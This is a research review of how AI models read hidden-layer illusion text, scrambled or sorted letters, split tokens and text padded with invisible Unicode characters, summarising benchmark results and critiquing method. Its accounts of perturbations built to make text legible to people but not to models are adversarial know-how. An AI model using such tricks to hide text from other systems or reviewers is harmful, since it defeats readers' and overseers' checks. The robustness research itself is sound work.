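In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 such pictures. The two phrases in each picture have the same number of words and the same length, about 17 characters on average. The researchers showed every picture at 512 by 512 pixels and at 64 by 64, to people and to six models current in the summer of 2026. Ten people took part, and each read a fifth of the pictures. A phrase counted as read only if every letter was right.

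The models received one of two prompts. The simple one asked for all the text in the image. The guided one explained that there were two layers, and told the model to read the outlines first and then ignore them, as if the picture were blurred. These are the results with the guided prompt:

| Reader | Outlined, 512 px | Shaded, 512 px | Outlined, 64 px | Shaded, 64 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7% | 96.3% | 0% | 98.7% |
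| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.7% | 1.0% | 0% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 99.3% | 0.3% | 0% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.0% | 0.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 94.0% | 0% | 0% | 98.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 0% | 0% | 98.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.0% | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |

With the simple prompt, no model read any of the shaded phrases at 512 pixels. At 64 pixels, the models read between 93.7% and 100% of them.

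The two layers differ in spatial frequency, which is how often the brightness of an image goes from light to dark and back over a given distance. A thin outline has a high spatial frequency and a broad smudge has a low one. A computer can break any image into waves of different frequencies, and blurring removes the high ones. Shrinking does much the same, because each cycle needs at least two pixels. A picture 512 pixels wide can fit 256 cycles across, while one 64 pixels wide can fit only 32.

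Suppose the large picture has an outline 2 pixels thick and a shaded letter 48 pixels wide. In the small picture, the outline would be only a quarter of a pixel thick, so it would blend into its surroundings. The shaded letter would still be 6 pixels wide, which is enough to recognise it.

Shrinking a picture this way adds no information about the letters, so whatever the models used to read the shaded phrases at 64 pixels was already present at 512. Their success with the small pictures also shows that they can recognise these letter shapes from shading. The models most likely fail at 512 because the outlines interfere, and İncidelen and colleagues suggest that the models may prioritise sharp detail over shading when a picture contains both.

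But shrinking also makes the shaded letters smaller, and the models might have trouble reading large, soft letters even with nothing on top of them. Testing the models on a picture of the shading alone at 512 pixels would show whether they do. İncidelen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the layers separately.

They also think that some models picked up a few real letters from the shading and filled in the rest. Their similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, gives only weak support for this, because an invented phrase of about the right length will match some letters by luck. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 0.27 on shaded phrases at 512 pixels with the guided prompt. It supplied a second phrase for about 80% of those pictures, so those phrases averaged about 0.34 each. At 64 pixels the outlined phrases had disappeared, yet Luna still supplied a second phrase for about 39% of the pictures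 and averaged 0.13 for the outlines, or about 0.33 per invented phrase. Its readings of the shading therefore scored hardly higher than its inventions. (Both calculations assume that it never gave more than two phrases per picture.)

The comparison with people isn't quite even. Participants had no limit on time or viewing distance, so they could make the 512-pixel picture look as small as the easier 64-pixel one by viewing it from eight times as far away. They also saw pictures at both sizes, and the paper doesn't report the order. Anyone who saw the small version of a picture first would already know its shaded phrase when they saw the large one.

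### Blurring and shrinking

Other experiments with hidden text help separate the effect of fine detail from that of size. Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, had an image generator hide words in the light and dark areas of realistic scenes, such as a city street. When they asked 11 models what the pictures contained, no model found more than 1.8% of the words. After they shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, the models read between 91% and 100% of the words. Instructions to zoom out or adjust the contrast made no difference, because the models had no means of doing either. When the researchers changed the brightness and contrast of one picture themselves, it hardly helped.

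Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SMSP*, hid digits, letters and Chinese characters in realistic scenes and in textures such as stripes. They also tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on characters against a plain white background, a control that Zhang and colleagues left out. The models read between 87.5% and 97.7% of these plain characters. All six averaged below 30% on both kinds of hidden text, while ten people read about 99%. The background distracted the people too, until they squinted or moved back.

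Tu and colleagues then imitated squinting by removing every frequency above a set limit, and imitated distance by shrinking the result and placing it on a white background. They gave the model the original picture together with three altered versions, from strongly to mildly processed. The most strongly processed version kept only waves with at most six cycles across the picture. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, went from 13% to 84% on hidden text.

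They also tried each adjustment without the other on that model:

| Versions added to the original | Large characters | Medium characters | Small characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered and shrunk | 77.2% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Filtered only | 42.8% | 88.9% | 91.2% |
| Shrunk only | 31.8% | 84.3% | 87.9% |

The second row is the most relevant to DecoyBench. Filtering alone, which keeps the hidden characters at their original size, let the model read most of the small and medium ones. This supports the idea that fine detail interferes with reading. The model needed both adjustments to read large characters, so size probably matters too.

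Gao and colleagues, however, found that shrinking pictures of hidden text helped, but shrinking and then re-enlarging them, which also removes fine detail, lowered accuracy. The amount of blur may partly explain the difference. In Tu and colleagues' tests, the model read 76.1% of the large characters but only 47% of the small ones with the strongest blur alone, and 15.1% of the large and 88% of the small with the mildest. A single level of blur can therefore easily be wrong for a given text. A useful next experiment would be to blur the DecoyBench pictures at several strengths without changing their size.

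### Training, fonts and stronger models

Gao and colleagues retrained different parts of a small Qwen model to find out where it was failing. Retraining only the vision encoder raised the model's accuracy on hidden text from 0% to 86.7%, while retraining only the language part left it at 0%. The original encoder evidently wasn't passing on the information that the language part needed. But the gains didn't carry over to puzzles in a different visual style, so the retrained encoder may have learned the look of these particular pictures.

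Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ArmorOCR*, found much the same with another method. They trained a model to match the output of a copy of itself. The copy was helped by seeing shrunk, stretched, rotated, flipped or compressed versions of each picture and by having the correct text, while the model itself had only the original picture. After further training on finding and reading text, the model's accuracy on words blended into AI-generated scenes had risen from 5.7% to 82.9%, but it reached only 8.2% on the visual illusions in a different benchmark. A model trained on Decoy Font might therefore do very well on DecoyBench without getting any better at reading the next font of this kind.

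A model could also solve the problem without retraining if it had a tool for editing images. İncidelen and colleagues describe no such tool in their test. Since all six models read nearly all the shaded phrases at 64 pixels, a model that could shrink the picture would probably score above 90%. It would first have to infer that the picture contained a second message, though the guided prompt reveals this. This would test a model's ability to examine a picture, which people were free to do in the original test.

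A slightly fainter outline or darker shading in the font might also let some models read the hidden phrase but not others. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, a 2026 study of how formatting affects vision-language models, accuracy on single words rose from low to high over a narrow range of contrast between text and background, and that range differed between models and font sizes. DecoyBench doesn't test this because it uses a single style, with one balance between outline and shading.

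The strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic weren't among the six, and the evidence on them is anecdotal. In Creative Bloq's *This optical illusion font was created to baffle AI*, Lu says that neither Claude Fable nor GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra could read the hidden text. In an online discussion titled *Decoy Font*, one user reported that GPT-5.6 found the second message after a hint that there was one, while Gemini found part of it and Claude found none. Another user posted an answer from GPT-5.6 Sol that gave both phrases correctly but also named the font. The phrases were SORRY ROBOT and HAPPY HUMAN, the sample text that circulates with the font, so the model may have known or looked up the answer. Testing the strongest models properly would require new phrases.

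Models can fail at this kind of task even when a much simpler program succeeds. *HueManity* (2025) hid characters in patterns of coloured dots, like those in tests for colour blindness. The best of nine multimodal models got 33.6% on the version with digits and 3% on the version that mixed letters and digits. People and ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network from 2015, were nearly perfect on both, so the pictures contain enough information for a machine to read them.

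### Language models trained on pictures of text

The models above learned most of their language from tokens. A few researchers have instead trained language models on images of text, with no tokenizer for the input. The best known of these models is PIXEL, from *Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022). A program draws each passage as an image and cuts it into patches. In training, the model is given the image with some patches hidden and learns to fill them in.

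PIXEL and BERT were tested on the same text, altered in ten ways drawn from the *Zéroe* benchmark, including inner-letter and full shuffles. The tasks included judging how two sentences relate and labelling words by part of speech. PIXEL was more robust than BERT to most of the changes, though this comes from a single run of each model. Its advantage in the word-labelling task was especially clear when look-alike characters replaced the normal ones.

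*MIXAR* (2026), which extends the approach to several languages and scripts, illustrates why. Replacing every possible letter in a passage with a look-alike changes almost all the character codes that a tokenizer receives but barely changes the picture, so MIXAR's accuracy fell less steeply than that of models with tokenizers. Scrambling letters does change the picture, so a model that receives pixels still has to learn that *probelm* is close to *problem*. Resistance to look-alikes is therefore not evidence that a model can read scrambled words.

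Later projects have tried other ways of converting pictures of text into input for a language model. *See the Text* (2025) replaces the tokenizer with a vision encoder already trained on other images. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) describes a model that draws each word as two-letter slices and averages them into one representation. With slices that don't overlap, *problem* would become `pr` + `ob` + `le` + `m`, and *probelm* would differ only in the third slice. A tokenizer might split the two words quite differently.

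*Hot-Start Chinese Language Modeling* (2026) trained a model to predict the next Chinese character from small pictures of the preceding ones. Its predictions remained robust even when it was trained on pictures that showed only the top half of each character. These halves stood alone, whereas Zhang and colleagues cut up idioms and joined each half to part of another character, so a reader also had to work out which strokes belonged together.

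Researchers have also begun to use such models to study human reading. *Reading Time Modeling with Pixel-Based Language Models* (2026) uses them to model how long people spend on words. It blurs part of the text to imitate how people see words just to the side of where they are looking. The imitation is still crude because it doesn't reproduce the gradual loss of sharpness away from the point of gaze.

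## Why words can be recovered without their letter order

A reader can recover a scrambled word only if what remains still identifies one word, whether it arrives as pixels, tokens or ink. The seven inner letters of *embedding*, two of them *d*, can be arranged in 2,520 different orders, but only one produces an English word. Recording the order would take about 11 bits, but a reader who knows English can work out the word from its letters without that information.

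Some words, such as *form* and *from*, contain the same letters, so the letters alone can't identify them. How much a language loses without letter order therefore depends on how many such words it has, how often people use them, and how well context distinguishes them. Sperduti and Moreo studied this for English in three experiments.

### Two sorting rules

Their experiments sort the letters of each word alphabetically instead of shuffling them. For a word with letters c₁ to cₙ, the two rules are:

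`inner sort = c₁ + sort(c₂ … cₙ₋₁) + cₙ`

`full sort = sort(c₁ … cₙ)`

The inner letters of *embedding* are *m, b, e, d, d, i, n*. In alphabetical order they are *b, d, d, e, i, m, n*, so the inner sort gives *ebddeimng*. The full sort gives *bddeegimn*. (The paper prints *bddeeimmng*, which has an *m* too many and a *g* out of order.)

*Embedding* and all its inner scrambles, such as *ebdimnedg* and *edmnbdieg*, sort to *ebddeimng*. The sorted string therefore keeps which letters the word has, how many of each and, under the inner sort, which come first and last. This is exactly the information left to a reader who ignores letter order.

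### How common collapsing words are

In the first experiment, Sperduti and Moreo sorted every distinct word in the British National Corpus, a collection of British writing and transcribed speech, and counted the words that collapsed. The corpus contains 96,986,707 words of running text, according to the British National Corpus' *The BNC in numbers*. The last two rows of the table combine that total with the paper's figures:

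| | Inner letters sorted | All letters sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words that collapse | 1,372 | 13,904 |
| Share of the 1,094,782 distinct words | 0.13% | 1.27% |
| Average occurrences of each | 1,828 | 2,567 |
| Total occurrences | 2.5 million | 36 million |
| Share of running text | 2.6% | 37% |

Sperduti and Moreo conclude that collapsing words are relatively rare in English. This is true of the list of distinct words, whether all letters are sorted or only the inner ones. In running text, it is true only when just the inner letters are sorted. When all letters are sorted, more than a third of the words on a page could be some other word.

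The paper's own counts agree with this estimate. It lists 36,231,306 "sentences" with a collapsing word under the full sort, but the corpus has 6,026,284 sentences. The larger figure must count a sentence once for each collapsing word in it, so the average sentence has about six collapsing words out of 16.

The two rules differ so much mainly because of short words. About 44% of the words in the corpus have fewer than four letters, and the inner sort can't change them. The full sort merges *on* with *no*, *was* with *saw* and *how* with *who*. A few very common words therefore produce most of the 36 million occurrences.

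Many of these words, though, share their letters only with obscure words. *With* has the same letters as *whit*, and *there* has the same letters as *three*, *ether*, *Ehret* and *Reeth*. A reader who sees the sorted letters of *with* and assumes the common word will hardly ever be wrong, so the 37% overstates how often a reader would really be in doubt. The counts may also miss some pairs. Several corpus sentences printed in the paper appear to have lost their word endings ("15,000 metre in height"), and removing the plural *s* would hide a pair like *fares* and *fears*.

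### What the context can settle

The second experiment used BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks. Sperduti and Moreo replaced each occurrence of a collapsing word with a blank and compared BERT's scores for the possible words. In "I am originally ___ New York", for example, BERT had to score *from* above *form*. The right word scored highest in 96.58% of cases for the inner sort and 97.01% for the full sort.

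The two percentages are close, but the full sort involves 14 times as many choices. If a reader made BERT's mistakes but recovered all the other words, about one word in 1,100 would be wrong under the inner sort. Under the full sort, about one in 90 would be wrong, or one every five or six sentences.

Some of BERT's success may not depend on context. A program that always chose the more common word would do very well on *with* and *whit*, and the paper doesn't report how such a program would do overall. Sperduti and Moreo infer that frequency matters little because they found almost no correlation between a word's frequency and BERT's accuracy on it (0.099 for the inner sort and 0.044 for the full sort). But the program's success would depend on how common a word is compared with the words it could be confused with, which this correlation doesn't measure.

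The results for individual words are better evidence that context helps. Someone who always guessed the more common word would never choose *form* over *from* or *cloud* over *could*. BERT chose *form* correctly 99.7% of the time and *cloud* 99.9%. Grammar alone is enough to identify the right word in most of these cases, since *could* rarely fits where *cloud* does.

BERT did much worse on *spectre*, which it preferred to *sceptre* in only 39.1% of cases. Both are nouns, so grammar doesn't help. It preferred *premiss* to *impress* in only 31.3% of cases, which is harder to explain that way and may come from the scoring. When BERT's tokenizer split a candidate into several tokens, the researchers averaged the pieces' scores at a single blank, which has room for only one token. This could put rare spellings at a disadvantage. In other cases the sentence is ambiguous. BERT filled the blank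 in "could you give me your number ___?" with *three* instead of *there*, and a person might do the same.

The largest limitation is that Sperduti and Moreo left the rest of each sentence intact. They acknowledge this, since they were testing whether collapsing words occur in different contexts, not whether BERT can read scrambled text. A reader of a fully sorted sentence would have to settle about six uncertain words at once, each part of the others' context.

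Longer words should need less help from context because few of them have anagrams. This may partly explain why context mattered little inside Llama models in *Word Form Matters*, which tested only words of ten or more letters.

### Training a model on sorted text

For the third experiment, Sperduti and Moreo trained three small BERT models from scratch on English Wikipedia. One learned from clean text, one from text with inner letters sorted and one from fully sorted text. They then tested the models on eight tasks from GLUE, the collection that Pham and colleagues also used. The first three columns of scores are for models trained for 500,000 steps, and the last two are for models trained four times as long:

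| GLUE task | Clean | Inner sort | Full sort | Inner sort, 2M steps | Full sort, 2M steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 0.852 | 0.824 | 0.844 | 0.855 | 0.848 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.831 | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | 0.195 | 0.106 | 0.072 | 0.138 | 0.083 |
| Does a text answer a question (QNLI) | 0.855 | 0.817 | 0.835 | 0.848 | 0.827 |
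| Similarity of meaning (STS-B) | 0.851 | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.838 | 0.823 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.847 | 0.785 | 0.858 | 0.842 | 0.844 |
| Does one sentence follow from another (MNLI) | 0.771 | 0.707 | 0.754 | 0.770 | 0.742 |
| The same, smaller set (RTE) | 0.498 | 0.494 | 0.519 | 0.537 | 0.527 |
| **Average** | **0.712** | **0.675** | **0.694** | **0.709** | **0.694** |

After equal training, the inner-sort model kept 95% of the clean model's average score, and the full-sort model kept 97%. On CoLA, the grammar task, both lost about half their score or more. RTE adds little to the comparison because all three models scored near chance.

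With longer training, the inner-sort model almost caught up with the clean model, but the full-sort model didn't improve. Sperduti and Moreo infer that sorting the inner letters disguises the information in a text, while sorting all the letters destroys some of it. However, they didn't train the clean model for longer, and it might have improved too. The inner-sort model's 0.709 therefore shows only that four times the training nearly made up for the sorting.

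The results after 500,000 steps don't fit the explanation well either. The full-sort model did better, even though the full sort can't contain more information, since sorting an inner-sorted word again produces the fully sorted one. The cause must be something else, such as how quickly the models learned or chance differences between training runs, and the paper gives only one score for each model at each stage. The full sort was also milder here than in the corpus count, because the researchers left words of up to three letters unchanged in both conditions, so *on* and *no* stayed distinct.

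Sorting a word's inner letters always turns *people* into *pelope*. Each model had its own tokenizer, built from its training text, so *pelope* became a single token for the inner-sort model, just as *people* was for the clean one. The inner-sort model learned English with a different, consistent spelling, and none of the models learned to unscramble words. If a user sorted the inner letters of scrambled text before giving it to the inner-sort model, the model would receive the same tokens for every scramble of a word. It would have no such protection against an unsorted *poelpe*.

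Sorting also hides the parts that related words share. *Play* becomes *paly* and *playing* becomes *pailnyg*, so a tokenizer can no longer split both words at the same stem. In the paper's sample sentence, the clean text takes 16 tokens, the inner-sorted text 19 and the fully sorted text 21. Part of the loss on GLUE may come from hiding these shared parts rather than from collapsing words.

### A network that receives unordered letters

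A model can also ignore letter order without any sorting. Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016), in *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network*, built the spelling corrector on which Pruthi and colleagues later based their word-recognition defence. It receives each word as three lists of letter counts. For *University*, they contain:

- first letter: U = 1
- inner letters: e = 1, i = 2, n = 1, r = 1, s = 1, t = 1, v = 1
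- last letter: y = 1

The network goes through a sentence one word at a time, keeps a memory of the earlier words, and chooses the correct spelling of each word from a vocabulary of 10,000.

Sakaguchi and colleagues tested the network on news text in which they had damaged every word of four or more letters, except those containing digits. They compared it with Enchant, a common spelling checker, and with a character-based convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short runs of letters:

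| Words corrected | Inner letters scrambled | One letter deleted | One letter inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 17.17% | 21.30% | 35.00% |
| Enchant | 57.15% | 37.01% | 88.54% |
| Semi-character network | 98.96% | 85.74% | 96.70% |

The 98.96% measures how well the three lists identify a word, because scrambling doesn't change what the network receives. The network's remaining mistakes on scrambled words were mostly anagrams, such as *there* for *three* and *trail* for *trial*, along with missed capitals. Deleting a letter caused more mistakes because it removes information. *Place* without its *l* is *pace*, and *mss* could be *mess*, *mass* or *miss*.

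The researchers also trained versions with less information about position. Accuracy was 98.68% when the input marked only which letter came first, 98.12% when it marked only which came last, and 96.79% when all the letters were in a single unordered list. Marking the first letter therefore helps slightly more than marking the last. The version with only the last letter marked confused *creditors* with *directors* and *views* with *wives*, pairs that the first letter would have distinguished.

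Context seems to have added little. When each training update took account of one word instead of three, accuracy on scrambled words fell from 98.96% to 98.69%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The network could still carry some memory from word to word, so this didn't remove context entirely. Identifying one of 10,000 words from its unordered letters is evidently not a demanding task, since a version with 50 units in its hidden layer instead of 650 still reached 98.48%.

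### Translating text with scrambled letters

Correcting a scrambled word is easier than performing a task on the whole text, such as translation. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) used neural models to translate scrambled French, German and Czech transcripts of TED talks into English. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the words and short phrases in a translation match those in a human translation.

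Networks trained on clean text performed much worse on scrambled text. A convolutional network scored 42.5 on clean French, 9.7 when the inner letters of each word were shuffled and 1.7 when all the letters were shuffled. Its translation of a German version of the scrambled-word email included "a little bit of crude oil in a little bit of recycling". A German speaker who didn't know the email translated it without trouble.

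Belinkov and Bisk tried two remedies. One was to represent each word by the average of its letters. The network assigns every letter a list of numbers and averages the lists for the letters in the word, so *form* and *from* have the same average. Scrambling then makes no difference to the translation. The other remedy was to leave the convolutional network as it was and train it on scrambled text. The table compares the two, with each network from the second remedy tested on the kind of text it was trained on:

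| Network | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, clean text | 42.5 | 34.8 | 26.0 |
| Convolutional, inner letters shuffled | 42.2 | 34.3 | 24.1 |
| Convolutional, all letters shuffled | 39.7 | 33.6 | 23.5 |
| Averaged letters, in any order | 34.3 | 27.5 | 3.7 |

The rows for shuffled text are better evidence about the value of letter order than BERT's choices from clean context, because here the context was scrambled too. Shuffling the inner letters of words lowered scores by 0.4 to 1.9 points, and shuffling all the letters, even in short words, lowered them by 1.2 to 2.8. For this task, a sentence with the letters shuffled within each word still contains most of the information a translator needs.

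The averaging network lost far more, especially in Czech. Belinkov and Bisk tentatively attribute the Czech result to the language's complex word forms. But the convolutional network scored 23.5 on fully shuffled Czech, so the loss of letter order can't be the main reason the averaging network scored 3.7. Averaging must have discarded something else the network needed, or made the remaining information harder to learn from.

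A convolutional network corrected only 17% of scrambled words in Sakaguchi's comparison, but Belinkov and Bisk found that a similar network can cope with scrambling after suitable training. An inherent limit of the design is therefore unlikely. Their finding doesn't explain the 17%, however, because the tasks and set-ups differ.

### Training on one kind of noise and testing on another

Training on scrambled text made the convolutional network robust to scrambling and to very little else. Belinkov and Bisk tested each network on every kind of damage, including random keyboard slips, with one wrong letter per word, and natural misspellings, which they collected from sources such as Wikipedia's edit history. These are the scores for French:

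| Trained on | Clean | Inner letters shuffled | All letters shuffled | Keyboard slips | Natural misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.5 | 9.7 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Inner letters shuffled | 42.5 | 42.2 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 18.2 |
| All letters shuffled | 39.5 | 39.1 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard slips | 38.5 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural misspellings | 28.8 | 8.4 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
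| Mix of the last three | 37.0 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on full shuffles also prepared the network for inner shuffles, because the network had learned to recover words without using letter order at all. Training on inner shuffles didn't prepare it for full shuffles, because it could rely on the first and last letters staying in place and failed when they moved.

Training the network on full shuffles lowered its score on keyboard slips from 8.3 to 3.1. A shuffled word has the right letters in the wrong order, so the network must ignore order and rely on which letters are present. A keyboard slip changes one letter and leaves the rest in place, so the network does better when it uses the order of the remaining letters.

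The networks' weights fit this account. Each filter in the convolutional network combines six neighbouring letters, with a weight for each position. If the six weights are equal, the filter adds up the letters and their order has no effect. Belinkov and Bisk found that training on full shuffles made the weights nearly equal, while training on keyboard slips or natural misspellings made them vary much more. Training on the mix produced variation in between.

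Only networks that had trained on natural misspellings translated them reasonably well. Their scores may overstate their ability, because the researchers drew the misspellings in the training and test texts from the same list, and a network could have memorised many of them. But natural misspellings also differ in kind from random noise. In a sample of about 40 German misspellings, 34% came from the way words sound, such as *Trozdem* for *Trotzdem*, and 32% were omissions, such as *Babysiter*. Shuffling or replacing letters produces few errors like these.

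Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) found in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* that artificial noise can help with natural misspellings if it includes the right errors. They left 60% of the words in their training text clean and divided the rest equally between deleted, inserted, replaced and swapped letters, with new errors on each pass through the text. They tested the network on German text with as many natural misspellings as their list allowed, which was about 39% of words. The training raised the translation score on this text from 12.5 to 23.3 and lowered the score on clean German by only 0.7.

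Karpukhin and colleagues then left out one type of error at a time to measure how much each contributed:

| Errors in the training text | BLEU on misspelled German | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All four types | 23.3 | – |
| Without deletions | 15.0 | −8.4 |
| Without insertions | 18.8 | −4.5 |
| Without replacements | 20.2 | −3.1 |
| Without swaps | 23.1 | −0.3 |

Swapped letters, the error closest to typoglycemia, contributed almost nothing. Deletions mattered most, which makes sense if omissions are as common as in the German sample. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions also matter because deleting or inserting a letter changes the distances between the others, so the network has to depend less on exact positions.

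The same training made little difference to translations of Reddit posts. The French-to-English score went from 23.6 to 24.1, and the English-to-French score from 21.1 to 20.6. Those posts differ from the training text more in their slang, new words, grammar and emoticons than in their spelling errors, which aren't especially common. Random errors also don't produce deliberate abbreviations such as *catho* for *catholique*, which drops five letters at once.

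## How models handle broken tokens and inserted characters

Scrambling the letters of *relationship* creates two problems for a language model. The letters are in the wrong order, and the tokenizer splits the word into fragments that the model has rarely or never processed together. Other changes insert characters that don't belong in the text. An ordinary test score combines the effects of these problems, so researchers have tried to test each one separately.

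Zhuo and colleagues did this with the GSM8K maths problems. The original version of their paper, from October 2025, inserted invisible characters. The revised version of February 2026, *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, adds typos and shuffled letters. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted the paper that year. Their figures below come from the February version unless attributed to the original.

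### Splitting words without changing them

A tokenizer's vocabulary includes single characters, so a researcher can bypass the usual cut and give the model `p` + `r` + `o` + `b` + `l` + `e` + `m` instead of `problem`. The text would look the same on a screen, so this test has no counterpart in human reading. It measures only how much a model depends on the tokens it learned from. Zhuo and colleagues got these results:

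| Model | Normal tokens | One token per character | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% | 97% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 91.4% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% | 93% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3% | 58.6% | 69% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 88.3% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 69.6% | 84% |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. The large models lost little of their score, while the smallest lost more than half. The large models' written working contained no mention of the odd tokens and no attempt to restore normal ones.

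Zhuo and colleagues also cut each word once at a random place and tokenized the two parts separately, so that *apple* might become `app` + `l` + `e`. They describe this as more complex because the model has to infer which letters each wrong fragment contains before it can reassemble the word. Qwen3-30B still scored 93.5% and Llama-3.1-70B 93.2%. Out of some 1,300 problems, they solved about eight and five fewer than normal, respectively. This test may be milder because a single cut leaves larger and more familiar pieces.

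*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 20 benchmarks with the text split into one token per character. Average retention was 90.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, 79.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and 62.0% for OLMo-2-7B. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82% to 66%, close to the drop in the table above. Guessing raises the averages, because many of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, OLMo fell from 77% to 32.4%. That is a retention of 42%, but only 14% if 25 points are subtracted from both scores to account for guessing. OLMo could hardly use the split text there, although a Qwen model of the same size lost less than three points.

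All these models had been instruction-tuned. Zheng and colleagues found that base models, which have only learned to continue text, wrote near-gibberish when the prompt was split into single characters. One base model, given a message from someone who liked having guests and wanted a recipe, began "I aam glade tio hear" and went on to mention guests at home, so it had evidently taken in part of the message. Zheng and colleagues think that models treat unusual tokens as misspellings. A base model imitates the errors as it continues the text, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to treat its reply as a separate turn. A tester who judged a base model by its output alone could therefore underestimate how much it had understood.

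### How much of the damage comes from splitting

Splitting words into smaller tokens seems to explain little of the drop in a capable model's score when words are scrambled. Qwen3-30B scored 91.4% with every character as its own token, but 40.7% when Zhuo and colleagues shuffled all the letters of every word longer than two letters. The comparison isn't exact, because shuffled words often still contain tokens of several letters. *Apepl*, for example, might become `ap` + `e` + `pl`. Testing shuffled words with each letter as its own token would separate the two effects more cleanly.

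Typos did even more harm, but the rule for making them is severe, with four errors in each chosen word. It deletes an inner letter, replaces a letter, swaps two neighbouring letters and inserts a random letter. Accuracy was 48.2% with 30% of words altered this way and 1.1% with all of them altered. When Zhuo and colleagues made only one type of error, deletions did the most harm and insertions the least. Deletions also did the most harm to Sakaguchi's spelling corrector.

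How much a small edit disrupts the tokens depends on the tokenizer. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, found that tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typos. A typo turns a familiar token into an unfamiliar set of fragments, while a tokenizer that already uses small pieces splits the two spellings more consistently. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) tested five tokenizers and found that character edits changed the token sequence 6 to 10 times as much as word edits at the same noise level. Part of that gap may come from character edits affecting more words, since altering one character in ten would damage about 41% of five-letter words.

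In *Tokenization Falling Short*, Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024) identified splitting as a weakness, part of what they called a "curse of tokenization". They found that larger models were better at unscrambling words but still struggled with long ones. A training method called BPE-dropout, which randomly varies how the tokenizer splits words, made models more resistant.

### Invisible characters

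Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every written character, includes 256 variation selectors. These invisible codes tell software which form of the preceding character to display, and they have no effect after an ordinary letter. Zhuo and colleagues took maths problems and inserted one, two or three of them, chosen at random, after every visible character, including spaces. The problems still look normal to a person, but the model receives single letters with meaningless tokens between them.

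In the original version, Qwen3-30B in thinking (reasoning) mode fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one invisible character after each letter. With three, it scored 2.2%, while DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 70.6%. In the February version, Qwen3-30B without thinking mode scored 43.4% with one inserted character, 4.7% with two and 2.6% with three. Llama-3.1-70B, which had lost about five points to splitting, scored only 10% with one inserted character. Splitting alone left Qwen3-30B at 91.4%, so most of its loss must come from the inserted characters.

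Models score lower when the inserted characters vary. Qwen3-30B scored 67.1% when all the inserted characters were the same and 2.2% when they came from the full set of 256 (presumably with three after each letter). Inserted characters also do more harm in longer prompts. Zhuo and colleagues put an irrelevant story about an arcade game before each problem. The longest version barely affected accuracy on clean text, but it lowered accuracy from 43.4% to 5.2% when one invisible character followed each letter.

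The results for the story need some caution. Scores on fully shuffled problems fell from 40.7% to 1.4% with the shortest story, although the story did no harm when 70% of the words were shuffled. Zhuo and colleagues describe the model as robust to the story in shuffled text and don't explain this drop. The same table gives 3.5% for clean text with the medium story, which is almost certainly a misprint, since the scores with the shortest and longest stories are 93.6% and 93.2%.

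They then replaced the invisible characters with a capital *A*, so that *the* became *tAhAeA*. The model scored 3.2% with one *A* after each letter, lower than with two. The tokenizer had often merged a single *A* with the letters next to it, so original and inserted letters shared a token. When Zhuo and colleagues forced one token per character, this anomaly disappeared. Here splitting the text helped the model by keeping the inserted letters separate from the original ones.

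### Writing out a clean copy

A model can deal with noise explicitly, by writing out a clean copy of the problem before solving it, or implicitly, by recovering the words internally. To find out how often Qwen3-30B made a copy, Zhuo and colleagues had the same model sort its own replies into three groups. These are the results with one invisible character after each letter and thinking mode off:

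| Prompt | Correct copy | Faulty copy | No copy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of noise | 22.4% | 44.9% | 32.7% | 43.4% |
| Told to remove the noise | 82.2% | 17.2% | 0.5% | 66.0% |
| Given one worked example | 87.5% | 12.4% | 0.1% | 78.8% |

The model copied out about two thirds of the problems without being asked, and it solved more of these than of the rest. That advantage comes entirely from the correct copies. The model solved 93% of the problems it copied correctly, 28% of those it copied wrongly, and 33% of those it didn't copy. The link between unprompted copying and success is only a correlation, since a correct copy may just be a sign that the model could read the problem anyway.

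The gain from prompting is stronger evidence because only the prompt changed, so the prompt must have caused the rise in problems solved. However, the prompt also told the model that the text contained invisible, meaningless characters, and some of the gain may come from that warning rather than from the copying.

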